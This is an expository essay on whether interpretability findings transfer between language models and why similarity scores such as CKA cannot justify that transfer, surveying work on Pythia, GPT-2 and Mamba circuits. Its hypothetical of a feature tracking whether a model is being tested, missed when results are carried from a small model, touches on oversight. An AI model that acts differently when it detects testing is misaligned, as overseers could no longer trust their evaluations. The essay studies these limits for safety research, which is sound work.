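# Using representational similarity to justify transferring interpretability results between models

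## What it means to carry an interpretability result from one model to another

Interpretability research studies how a neural network turns its input into its output. A language model converts each piece of a text into a vector of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. The numbers at a given layer are the model's activations, or its representation of the input. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. Researchers try to work out what these numbers represent and what each part of the network does. They nearly always study one model at a time, so each finding is established only for that model.

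In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) ask whether interpretability findings transfer between models. The conjecture that they do is called the universality hypothesis, and it can concern models that differ only in their random initialization, or in size, architecture or training data. Wang and colleagues expect models to be partly but not completely alike, so whether a particular finding transfers remains an open question in each case. A tempting shortcut is to measure how similar the two models' activations are and, if the similarity is high, assume the finding holds for both. This would be most useful for transferring findings from a small model to a large one, because large models are the ones in use and the hardest to analyze.

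### Four things one might carry

A circuit is the subset of a model's components that produces a given behaviour, with an account of what each component does. For example, if "Ada Kowalski" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again later, a language model tends to predict "Kowalski" next. In transformers, an induction circuit produces this prediction. One attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) marks each word with the word before it. A later head locates the position marked "Ada" and copies the word there, "Kowalski".

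A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from a model's activations. A researcher might record the activations $x$ for each of a few thousand sentences, half in the past tense and half in the present, and fit weights $w$ and an offset $c$ so that the sign of $w\cdot x + c$ gives the tense.

A steering vector changes a model's behaviour instead of reading it. To make one for politeness, researchers take the average activation over polite replies and subtract the average over blunt ones. They then add the difference to the residual stream while the model generates text. If the vector works, the replies become more polite.

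A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features:

$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x+b_i),\qquad \hat x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

The encoder weights $w_i$ determine how strongly feature $i$ is present, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the decoder direction $d_i$ is what the feature contributes to the reconstruction $\hat x$. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large $f_i$, which keeps most features at zero on any one input. Wang and colleagues found a feature for the phrase "more or less" in layer 6 of Pythia, a small transformer, and a matching one in layer 12 of Mamba, a model with a different architecture and twice as many layers.

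Interpreting a model takes a lot of compute and labor. Wang and colleagues trained 36 SAEs, one for each layer, to cover two models with only about 160 million and 130 million parameters. Each SAE has 24,576 features, and somebody still has to find out what each feature responds to. Some experiments, such as switching off every component in turn, are practical on small models but not on large ones. Developers also replace their models so quickly that a careful study of one may come out after its successor is released.

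### Comparing two models on the same inputs

To compare two models, researchers feed both the same $N$ inputs and record the activations at one layer of each. This gives two tables, $R$ and $R'$, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Each row refers to the same input in both tables, but neuron 12 in one model has nothing to do with neuron 12 in the other, and the models may have different numbers of neurons. So anyone who designs a similarity measure must first decide which differences between the tables it should ignore. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) classifies several dozen measures partly by which transformations of the activation space leave the score unchanged.

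Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, avoids the problem of the columns by comparing inputs with inputs. For each model one computes the inner product of every pair of rows, which gives an $N\times N$ table of how alike the model's representations of any two inputs are. One then centres both tables and takes the cosine of the angle between them, as if each were one long vector. For linear CKA, the usual version:

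$$\mathrm{CKA}(R,R')=\frac{\langle \bar K,\bar K'\rangle_F}{\|\bar K\|_F\,\|\bar K'\|_F},\qquad \bar K=H R R^{\top} H,\qquad H=I-\tfrac{1}{N}\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}.$$

Here $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle_F$ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two tables, $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the corresponding length, and $H$ is the centring matrix. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating, shifting or uniformly rescaling either space leaves the score unchanged, but stretching a space along one axis changes it.

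Several other measures recur in the literature.

- SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) begins by discarding directions with little variance, usually keeping enough to account for 99 per cent of it. It then finds pairs of directions, one in each space, along which the inputs correlate most strongly, and averages the correlations. It ignores rotation, shifts and uniform rescaling.
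- Orthogonal Procrustes finds the rotation or reflection that brings one set of activations closest to the other, and the score is the distance that remains. It ignores only rotations and reflections, so anyone who wants to ignore scale and position too has to normalise the data first.
- For nearest-neighbour overlap, one lists the $k$ inputs closest to each input in each model and takes the average share that appears on both lists. Rotation and uniform rescaling leave it unchanged, and so does any distortion, however large, that leaves the lists intact.
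- Regression R² is the share of the variance in one model's activations that the best linear function of the other's can predict. The fit absorbs any invertible linear change in the predicting space, but only rotation and uniform rescaling in the predicted one, so the score from A to B generally differs from the score from B to A.
- Model stitching means running the first layers of one model, then a fitted function, then the last layers of the other, and checking whether the combination still does its task. It ignores whatever the fitted function can undo, usually any affine change (a linear change plus a shift).

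Researchers disagree about how much a similarity measure should ignore. Klabunde and colleagues report an argument that it should ignore every invertible linear change, because the next linear layer could reverse the change without affecting the network's behaviour. Critics reply that any two full-rank representations would then count as identical whenever there are more neurons than inputs, and that training is itself sensitive to such changes.

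Transferring a result from one model to another requires a map, a function fitted from the source model's activations $x$ to the target's activations $y$, usually of the form $y\approx Ax+b$. None of these scores provides one. A linear CKA of exactly 1 means that some combination of rotation, shift and rescaling turns one model's activations into the other's on the inputs tested, but it doesn't identify that combination. A steering vector $v$ is a difference between activations, so the offset $b$ cancels and the vector becomes $Av$ in the target. A probe has to read the target's activations, so one must invert the map, or fit another from target to source, before the old weights apply. An SAE needs maps in both directions, because its decoder vectors transfer like steering vectors and its encoder weights transfer like probes.

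A circuit has no single vector to multiply by $A$. Carrying a circuit to another model means pairing its components, such as attention heads, with components in that model and then checking that each pair performs the same function. A similarity score for two whole layers doesn't show which components to pair.

### From a score to a conclusion

Written out, the inference looks like this.

Premise 1: an interpretability result holds in the source model.

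Premise 2: on some set of inputs, the source's and the target's representations have a high similarity score.

Conclusion: the result holds in the target model.

"Holds" can mean at least three things here, and they call for increasingly demanding evidence:

1. The carried tool works in the target. The probe classifies correctly, or the vector steers.
2. The target uses the same mechanism as the source.
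3. A negative finding carries over. If there is no such feature in the source, there is none in the target.

Anyone with access to the target model and some labelled data can easily test whether a carried tool works by applying it to the target and comparing it with a native tool, built there from scratch. After this test, they no longer need the similarity score. Inferring from similarity that the tool works is therefore useful only when nobody has run the test or when running it would take too many resources.

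A tool that works on both models does not prove that they share a mechanism. A probe may read a property that is present in the activations but doesn't affect the output, and checking this requires changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes. Mechanisms can also have the same general structure but differ in a detail that matters. Wang and colleagues found induction circuits in Mamba that resemble those in transformers, except that Mamba often writes the information about a word into its running memory at the next word, so someone who followed the transformer's circuit diagram exactly would often look at the wrong position.

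Mistakes in transferring results would do the most harm when the finding is negative. Suppose a thorough search of a small model finds no feature that tracks whether somebody is testing it. A larger, similar model could still have one, and Wang and colleagues' comparison of Pythia and Mamba shows why. For every Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most closely over a million tokens (words or pieces of words). The best matches had an average correlation of 0.681, compared with 0.725 against a second Pythia model trained from a different random seed. Both averages are high, since random dictionaries of the same size and sparsity averaged below 0.2. But the search starts from Pythia's features, so a feature that only Mamba has does not affect the average. Finding such a feature requires searching in the other direction, which Wang and colleagues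 also did.

Another difficulty is that a feature missing from the source's dictionary may well be present in the source model. When Wang and colleagues trained a second set of SAEs on the same Pythia model, the matches between the two sets still averaged only 0.806. A larger target model could also plausibly contain something new that builds on what the small model has. Wang and colleagues list this possibility among the questions a theory of universality should settle.

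### The platonic representation hypothesis

The most general reason to expect interpretability results to transfer between models comes from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024). *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes that networks with different objectives and training data, even different kinds of data such as images and text, converge toward one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave. On this analogy, images and text are shadows of the same world, and models recover more of that world as they improve.

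Huh and colleagues rely partly on earlier stitching work by Lenc and Vedaldi (2015), who joined vision networks trained on different image collections and kept good performance. They also compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. When they gave images to vision models and the matching Wikipedia captions to language models, the nearest-neighbour overlap was higher for language models that predicted text better.

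They also offer reasons. The more tasks a representation has to serve, the fewer representations will do; a larger model can get closer to whatever optimum exists; and deep networks lean toward simple solutions, more strongly as they grow. For one idealised learner they derive the result mathematically. If the learner's job is to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs, the inner product of its representations of $a$ and $b$ tends, up to a constant, to

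$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

a quantity that depends only on how often the two occur together. It comes out the same for pictures as for words, provided that each observation determines the underlying event exactly. Captions plainly don't do this, and Huh and colleagues admit that real observations lose information.

If the hypothesis is right, a simple function should be enough to translate between two good models, as Huh and colleagues point out, and carrying over a probe or steering vector requires such a function. But the argument supports transfer between two large models better than transfer from a small model to a large one. Huh and colleagues suggest that two small models may both miss the optimum and settle on different solutions, and the weaker vision models they tested did vary more. A small source model may therefore be some distance from the solution on which large models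 converge. The measured agreement was also modest, with a highest overlap of 0.16 between vision and language models on a scale that ends at 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or real difference.

Several groups re-examined this evidence in 2026. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that model size by itself inflates the scores. For two unrelated representations of width $d$ on $n$ inputs, the expected CKA is of order $d/n$ rather than zero. Researchers also commonly report the best-matching pair of layers, which favours deeper models because they have more pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the pairing of inputs many times, recomputing the best score each time, and counting only what exceeds nearly all the shuffled results. Over 204 vision–language pairs, this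 correction reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. As language models became more capable, their representations increasingly matched those of vision models in which inputs are neighbours, though not in how far apart the inputs are. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and regard it as refining the platonic one rather than refuting it.

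Even the overlap in nearest neighbours may reflect only coarse similarity. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the pool of candidate neighbours from 1,024 items to 15 million, and the overlap between a vision and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two models can share a neighbour in a small pool because it contains nothing closer. With more candidates, the vision model's nearest neighbour to a car might be another car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a car of the same make.

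You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, dispute that the agreement is only local. For each model, they linked all the inputs by the shortest possible tree, and they found that the trees of more capable models also share more links, after the same kind of correction. When they required the link lengths to match as well, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that about 88 per cent of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree adds little. They also argue that applying the shuffling correction to the best of many layer pairs can itself destroy a trend in CKA. Doing so changed the rank correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family, but the trend survived in the Pythia family. At fixed layers, the corrected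 trend kept its sign in every family they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), there is also no consensus on what the models would be converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more philosophical objection that similar internal structure is not enough to show that two models represent the same thing.

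Most of these results pair a language model with a vision model, but interpretability researchers mostly want to transfer results from one language model to another, where the evidence is more encouraging. Koepke and colleagues found that overlap between models of the same kind of data held steady as the pool grew. Shi and colleagues found almost no decline between Pythia models of 410 million parameters when they increased the number of items from 256 to 16,384. However, this is about the easiest case, because those models differ only in their random seed.

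The value of matching nearest neighbours also depends on the tool being transferred. Probes and steering vectors are directions, and an SAE is a large collection of them. Two models can have the same nearest neighbours for every input even if one space is bent relative to the other. A straight line in the first space is then a curve in the second, and no affine map can carry a direction across faithfully. Using platonic convergence to justify transferring a steering vector therefore requires the models to have similar geometry, which is still disputed.

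## What a high similarity score leaves undetermined

Even when two models have the same geometry, with a linear CKA of exactly 1, a probe copied from one can fail in the other, and a proposed map between them can be completely wrong. Real pairs of models rarely come close to this score.

### A rotated copy

Suppose model A has only two coordinates at some layer. The first, $x_1$, is positive for sentences in the past tense and negative for sentences in the present. The second, $x_2$, is the sentence's length compared with the average, and is unrelated to tense. A probe with weights $w=(1,0)$ and no offset classifies tense perfectly.

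Now build model B by giving A's space a quarter turn and adjusting the next layer's weights to undo it:

$$y=Qx,\qquad Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad\text{so } y=(-x_2,\;x_1).$$

B produces the same output as A for every input. Its table of activations is $R'=RQ^{\top}$, and because $Q^{\top}Q=I$,

$$R'R'^{\top}=RQ^{\top}QR^{\top}=RR^{\top}.$$

Every inner product between two inputs is the same in both models, so CKA is exactly 1. But the copied probe computes $w\cdot y=-x_2$, so it labels short sentences as past and long ones as present, and gets about half of them right. A steering vector of $(1,0)$ would also change B's length coordinate instead of its tense coordinate. Multiplying both vectors by $Q$, which turns $(1,0)$ into $(0,1)$, makes them work again.

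Few researchers would copy a probe without a map, so the more serious worry is a bad map. Suppose somebody proposes $UQ$ instead of $Q$, where $U$ is a random rotation. The CKA between the two models is still 1, because the calculation doesn't involve the map. Applying the bad map to A's activations and comparing the result with B's also gives 1. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó et al., 2021) makes the general point that if a score ignores some class of transformations, any transformation in that class leaves the score at 1 but can greatly change the performance of a network that receives the transformed activations. One therefore can't use CKA to choose a map, because every rotation of the best map gets the same score.

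*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports the same experiment on real models. The researchers paired layers of Pythia language models in four configurations, each from a smaller model to a larger one of at most 410 million parameters. They fitted a linear map on half of 240 short passages and scored it on the other half. Their descriptive test accepted a map if either its R² or the models' CKA exceeded 0.5. They then applied this test to five kinds of null, which are candidates built to carry no genuine correspondence. To make these, they followed the fitted map with a random rotation, shuffled which activations went with which inputs, replaced the target's activations with random noise of the same covariance, fitted the map on disjoint text, or used an untrained target.

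The rotation lowered the median R² from 0.82 to −0.96 but left CKA at 0.61. Always guessing the average gives an R² of 0, so the rotated map did much worse than that. A drop of roughly this size is expected. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random rotation makes the predictions almost unrelated to the target, so their variance adds to the error. This makes the error about twice the target's variance, which puts R² near −1.

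The descriptive test accepted 12 of the 20 null cases. CKA alone would have accepted all 12, and R² alone only 2. More data helps with R². When the researchers scored maps on the same inputs used to fit them, R² accepted 80 per cent of the nulls at eight inputs and 20 per cent at 8,192. More data cannot help CKA here, because CKA does not depend on the map. CKA did reject the untrained target, with a median score of 0.03, although untrained models do not always score so low.

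The researchers also tested each map by intervention. They added a perturbation to the source's residual stream at one position, sent the same perturbation through the map into the target, and compared how the two models' predictions shifted. Over 480 interventions per configuration, the shifts correlated at a median of 0.80 for the genuine map, which passed in all four configurations. The median was within 0.01 of zero for every kind of null, and all of the nulls failed. One of them, the map fitted on disjoint text, had a median R² of 0.65, so a fairly high R² on held-out data isn't conclusive evidence that a map is genuine either.

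They repeated the exercise on ESM-2, a family of protein language models, where the descriptive test accepted 12 of 15 null cases. The rotation lowered R² to −0.64 and again left CKA unchanged. Here R² barely distinguished even a trained target from an untrained one, at 0.47 for the genuine map and 0.39 for a map into an untrained target. The intervention test separated them easily, with a correlation of 1.00 for the genuine map and 0.03 for the other.

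The descriptive test was arguably too lenient, since researchers who had a particular map would check its R² rather than rely on CKA. That check would have removed most of the false acceptances in Pythia. But researchers who infer from a similarity score that a result transfers usually have no map, so CKA or a similar measure is their only evidence. A more practical limitation is that the intervention test compares predictions over a shared vocabulary, which Pythia models have but language models from different developers often don't.

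The test against nulls is also fairly weak. In a separate experiment within single Pythia models, the researchers labelled each SAE feature by the next token most over-represented when the feature was active. A threshold on this over-representation rejected all 16 nulls. But when they removed 405 of the accepted features one at a time, only 45 per cent of the removals specifically hurt prediction of the labelled token, compared with 0.5 per cent for matched control features. The removal test may account for part of the shortfall, since in the larger model it often missed directions that the researchers had constructed to affect the token. Still, two features with the same label in different models may well have different effects on prediction.

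### A feature too small to register

In the first example, B still contains everything A contains, and the right map recovers it. The score can also be high when B entirely lacks something that A contains.

Let model A have two centred, uncorrelated coordinates. The first tracks the topic of the text and has a variance of 100. The second tracks whether the text looks like a test, and has a variance of 1. Model B has the topic coordinate and nothing else. For centred tables one can write linear CKA in terms of columns instead of rows, which makes the sum easy:

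$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\|R'^{\top}R\|_F^2}{\|R^{\top}R\|_F\,\|R'^{\top}R'\|_F}=\frac{100^2}{\sqrt{100^2+1^2}\times 100}=\frac{10000}{100.005\times 100}\approx 0.99995 .$$

More generally, if A's features are uncorrelated with variances $\lambda_i$, and B keeps some of them unchanged and lacks the rest, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{\text{all}}\lambda_i^2}} .$$

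This formula squares the variances, so a feature whose typical size is a tenth of another's has a hundredth of the variance and a ten-thousandth of the weight.

The other common measures also show high similarity between A and B. SVCCA, with its usual cut-off at 99 per cent of the variance, returns a perfect score because the first coordinate accounts for 100/101 of the variance, or 99.01 per cent, and the second is discarded before the comparison. Regression R² is exactly 1 from A to B and 0.99 from B to A. Orthogonal Procrustes, after the usual normalisation, gives a squared distance of about 0.01 on a scale that runs to 2, which is small but much larger than CKA's shortfall of 0.00005.

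No map between the models can recover the coordinate that B lacks. A probe cannot detect test-like text in B, and a steering vector along that coordinate in A maps to zero in B. If a researcher studied B and relied on the similarity score of 0.99995 to transfer the results to A, they would wrongly conclude that A does not represent test-like text either.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) provide some evidence in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that features with so little variance do matter. They deleted the principal components (the uncorrelated directions in which the activations vary) from the last layer of BERT, an older language model, one at a time, starting with the smallest. After deleting components, they tested how well a probe could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted a similarity measure as detecting the change once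 it exceeded the distance between two BERT models that differ only in random seed. CKA distance exceeded this baseline only after they had deleted 97 per cent of the components. By then the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent, where chance is 50.

Orthogonal Procrustes crossed its own baseline once about 85 per cent of components had been removed, when accuracy was 70 per cent. PWCCA, a weighted variant of canonical correlation, crossed its baseline at about 55 per cent, when accuracy was still 75 per cent. But PWCCA was also very sensitive to the random seed. It measured a greater distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. When Ding and colleagues extended these checks to over 30,000 comparisons, Procrustes did consistently well, but no measure beat chance in one set of cases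 concerning accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of input.

Csiszárik and colleagues passed the activations of one image classifier into another through a bottleneck of 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. Choosing those dimensions to preserve the second network's predictions worked better than choosing them to preserve as much variance as possible. So variance is at best a rough guide to what a network uses, yet CKA weights features by the square of their variance.

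### When scores and behaviour disagree

The two examples concern models that differ despite a high score, but models can also be similar despite a low one. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched together image classifiers that differed only in their initialization, and fitted the connecting map in two ways. One was least squares, which brings the first network's activations as close as possible to the second's and so gives the best possible R². The other was to train the map so that the combined network reproduced the second network's predictions. The trained maps reached nearly the original accuracy in one of the architectures and performed well in the others, whereas the least-squares maps performed very badly at several layers.

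They then started from a least-squares map and trained it further. As the predictions improved, both R² and CKA fell. R² had to fall, because the least-squares map already maximizes it, but CKA did not have to. In a last experiment, they stitched a network to itself and trained the map to lower CKA while keeping the accuracy. Accuracy hardly changed, but CKA dropped below 0.7, which is lower than the 0.92 average for successful stitches between separately trained networks of a similar design.

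Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, found the same weakness more broadly: one can often change a CKA value a good deal without much changing what the network does. Braun and colleagues (2025) later analysed mathematically how representation and function can vary independently in deep linear networks, which can be solved exactly. For example, a two-layer linear network computes $W_2W_1x$, and its hidden representation is $W_1x$. Since one can adjust $W_2$ to undo any invertible linear change to that representation, one can stretch the representation almost arbitrarily without changing any output. One can also keep $W_1$ and replace $W_2$, which gives two networks with identical hidden representations, and so a CKA of 1, but arbitrarily different outputs. Nonlinear layers limit how much one can change the hidden representation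 while preserving the outputs, but they don't prevent two networks with identical hidden representations from having different outputs.

Image classifiers with more similar representations can agree less often in their predictions. Jones and colleagues (2022) had proposed that adversarially robust networks, which are trained to withstand small malicious changes to their inputs, all learn much the same representations. If so, a careful study of one robust network would apply to the rest. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tested this idea with four similarity measures at several levels of robustness. On ImageNet1k, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, more robust networks had more similar representations by all four measures, but they agreed less often about what was in the picture. Robust networks are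 also less accurate, which leaves more room for disagreement, but agreement was far below the maximum possible given the differences in accuracy.

By three of the four measures, the representations were *more* alike on images that the networks classified differently than on images they classified the same way. The researchers traced the disagreements to the final layer, which turns the representation into a choice of class. When they replaced the final layers with new ones trained on the same representations, the networks agreed more often, even though the new layers were less accurate. Klabunde and colleagues had allowed for this in an earlier survey, where they wrote that if two networks behave differently, their representations must differ somewhere unless the final layer explains the difference in behavior.

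This result partly supports similarity scores, because the representations were compatible and a newly trained probe could exploit that. But the inference from similar representations to similar behaviour failed. The similarity also depended on the data. On CIFAR-10 and a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, only nearest-neighbour overlap rose reliably with robustness on ordinary images.

### Comparing what representations do

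If similarity scores are such an unreliable guide to function, it seems sensible to compare function directly. Stitching does this. Unlike a score, it provides an explicit map between the models and evidence that the target's later layers can do their task with the mapped representations. That evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because a trained map can succeed for the wrong reasons.

Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched together networks that rely on quite different cues, for example when only one of them relies on colour. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, reproduced the problem in a controlled setting. They trained a network on small photographs with added pixels whose colour indicated the class. The network relied on the pixels and did barely better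 than chance on ordinary photographs. They then fed its activations into the later layers of a network that had learned to recognise the objects themselves. When they did this at deep layers, the combined network's predictions closely matched the second network's own. This is probably because a deep layer has already sorted the images into ten classes, so the map between the networks only has to match one network's ten clusters to the other's, regardless of how the first network arrived at them.

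The map can even learn to use cues that neither network uses. Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched together two networks trained on images without the coloured pixels, but fitted the map on images that contained them. The stitched network came to rely on the pixels. Anyone who measured only its accuracy would mistakenly attribute the map's ability to the two original networks.

Their remedy is to change the images used for fitting. Starting from random noise, they adjust an image until the first network's activations nearly match those for a real photograph. They then train the map so that the combined network responds to the artificial image as the second network does on its own, and test the result on real photographs. If both networks rely on the same cues, the second network responds to the artificial image much as it would to the photograph, and the map is fitted correctly. Otherwise,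 the second network doesn't recognise the image, and the map learns nothing useful. With this method, agreement at deep layers fell to chance for the pixel-reading network. The method also mostly stopped the map from exploiting unfamiliar pixels.

Passing this test shows that the two networks respond to and ignore similar things, at least at the layer in question, which neither CKA nor ordinary stitching can show. But Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they point out that there is no independent standard of functional similarity to check their results against. Adapting the method to language models would also take some work, because text consists of discrete tokens, which can't be adjusted gradually the way pixels can.

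Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, takes a different approach, and uses interventions in both models. The method learns a rotation $Q_i$ for each model $i$, which gathers the information relevant to behaviour into a few coordinates and leaves the rest elsewhere. A mask $D$ selects those few coordinates. One then replaces them in one model's activation with the corresponding coordinates from another model:

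$$h_i^{\text{new}}=Q_i^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,Q_i h_i+D\,Q_j h_j\big].$$

If the models represent the information the same way, model $i$ should now behave as though it had received model $j$'s input. The rotations are trained on swaps in both directions and on swaps between two inputs of the same model, which makes them less likely to rely on information that the model doesn't use. The reported score is the share of correct responses in the worst direction.

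Grant's main test was a counting task, in which a network reads up to 20 items and must then produce the same number of response tokens. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, keep a running count in their hidden state, while small transformers trained on the task recompute the count at each step from the earlier tokens. CKA gave a fairly high similarity between the hidden states of the two kinds of network, but swapping hidden states between them didn't transfer the count. A researcher who relied on the score here would have wrongly applied an account of one network's mechanism to the other.

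The same task shows how ordinary stitching can overstate the similarity between two networks. Stitching between two recurrent networks worked almost perfectly through a two-dimensional map, while Grant's method needed about four dimensions. Stitching replaces the target's whole activation, so the map needs to produce only one workable state for each correct response, and it may use directions that have no effect in the source. Swapping part of an activation is harder because the new part has to work with the rest of the target's activation. Grant also cites Hernandez and colleagues (2022), who could stitch a late layer of one network into distant layers of another, so successful stitching between two layers doesn't show that they correspond.

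The method can also test a narrower claim, such as whether two networks represent *number* in the same way. Networks trained to reproduce a count, give its remainder after division by four, or round it to a multiple of three each had a usable number variable, but these variables weren't fully interchangeable. In a trial on 1.5-billion-parameter language models fine-tuned to be toxic or non-toxic, information transferred more successfully between toxic models than between toxic and non-toxic ones. Grant found no significant difference for the non-toxic models, so the method is not yet a working toxicity detector. Most of the other experiments used very small networks, and the method can't guarantee that a swap leaves out all irrelevant activity.

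Functional and causal comparisons can justify claims that a similarity score can't, but they require experiments in the target model. Fitting a map and running a few hundred interventions usually takes far less work than discovering a circuit from scratch. But these comparisons are no better than a score at showing that something is absent. In the earlier example, model A tracks test-like text and model B doesn't. On any task that depends only on topic, stitching the models together in either direction would not reduce performance, and swapping the topic coordinate would work both ways, even though A has a feature that B lacks.

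## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 and Pythia

A language model should continue the text "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect-object identification. It is a popular test case for circuits because small models can do it and because it has a simple solution, which is to choose the name that has appeared only once. The usual measure of performance is the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" as the next token minus its raw score for "John".

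Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, does the task. In outline, attention heads carry out three steps:

1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pass on which name is the repeated one and where it is.
3. Name-mover heads use this information to attend to "Mary" instead of "John", and copy "Mary" to the end of the text as the prediction.

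GPT-2 also has copy-suppression heads. When the model is about to predict a word that has already appeared in the text, these heads lower that word's score. In this task, they lower the score of "Mary", the correct answer.

The evidence for each step comes from path patching. To test whether a head affects the output through the name movers, researchers first run the model on the original prompt and on a version in which Mary gives the drink. They then rerun the original prompt with that head's output taken from the altered version and all other heads frozen, and record what the name movers compute as a result. Finally, they run the original prompt again with these recorded values substituted into the name movers and measure how far the logit difference falls.

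### What recurs across training and size

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for the same circuit in the Pythia models, which share an architecture and training data but differ in size. They analysed the circuit in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. A 70-million-parameter model never learned the task. Pythia's developers had saved 154 checkpoints, or copies, of each model during training. All of these models are very small by 2026 standards, so the results are early evidence that circuits can recur, but they don't establish much about current systems.

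For each of the three steps, they measured what share of the effect comes from the expected heads. For the second step, for example, they divided the effect that S-inhibition heads have on the output through the name movers by the effect that all earlier heads have by the same route. The shares were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that act directly on the output. Once the circuit had formed, the shares stayed fairly level for the rest of training, and they were also high in the larger models. This is good evidence that the same three steps recur, although a sizeable part of some steps may come from heads that fit none of the known types.

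The individual heads were much less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, out of 300 billion in total. Other heads took over, and the model still did the task equally well. Anyone who wants to intervene on the circuit needs to know which heads are in it, and a list made at one checkpoint can be wrong for a later checkpoint of the same model, even though the three-step description still applies.

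Larger models also used more components. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.72 for this task and between 0.6 and 0.9 across four tasks, though over only a handful of model sizes. Tigges and colleagues think several heads share the same role in the larger models. The 160-million-parameter model, the smallest that can do the task, had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, but other Pythia models did, so someone who studied only the smallest model would have missed them.

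A more serious discrepancy is that copy-suppression heads hurt performance on the task in GPT-2 but help in Pythia. By the time these heads act in Pythia, both names already have high scores, and the heads lower the score of whichever name appears more often, which is "John". Removing them should improve GPT-2's performance and worsen Pythia's. A researcher who carried over the GPT-2 account would have correctly expected Pythia to have copy-suppression heads but wrongly expected them to hurt performance.

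Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied GPT-2 medium in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, which is mainly about components that serve more than one task. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, summarise the two sets of results as showing that GPT-2 small and medium share one circuit for this task and the Pythia models share a different one. GPT-2 and Pythia follow the same three steps but don't use quite the same parts to carry them out, so whether the circuits count as different depends on how detailed the description is.

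Researchers found the circuit in each model separately and then compared the results, without starting from a similarity score. The findings therefore support the idea that circuits recur, but don't show that a score would have predicted it. The test was also easy, since the Pythia models share the same training data and the task is simple. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which small models can't do, may allow a greater variety of algorithms. They tracked the size and membership of circuits for three other simple tasks, but the indirect-object task was the only one for which they checked whether the algorithm stayed the same.

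### Mamba, which has no attention heads

A model with a different architecture is a harder test. Mamba has no attention heads, so it has nothing to pair with a name mover or an induction head. Instead, each layer carries a running memory, or state, from one token to the next. Wang and colleagues compared Pythia with Mamba and used path patching to trace Mamba's induction circuit on texts like "Ada Kowalski ... Ada".

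They replaced the state just before the second "Ada", one layer at a time, with the state from a text that had a different surname. Layer 17 of 24 had by far the largest effect on the prediction, layer 20 had a smaller one, and the other layers hardly mattered. They then found that the surname had entered layer 17's state at the token *after* "Kowalski". They traced the information to a short convolution, which blends each token with the few before it and had combined "Ada" and "Kowalski" into a single entry.

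This is broadly the transformer's algorithm, but a convolution replaces the first attention head, and the entry goes into memory one token late. Wang and colleagues saw the same delay in an early look at the indirect-object task, and they don't know what causes it.

Their comparison of features could not have revealed this delay, because they trained the SAEs on the residual stream between layers and the delay occurs in the state inside a layer. The average correlation between matched features was high, and more than a quarter of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, but features with near-perfect matches mostly respond to single words, word endings or punctuation. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8 with their matches, often because the two features shared a theme but responded most strongly to different examples of it. The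 change of architecture seems to have made little difference to how well features matched. For over 60 per cent of Pythia's features, the correlation with the best match in Mamba was within 0.05 of the correlation with the best match in a second Pythia model trained from another random seed.

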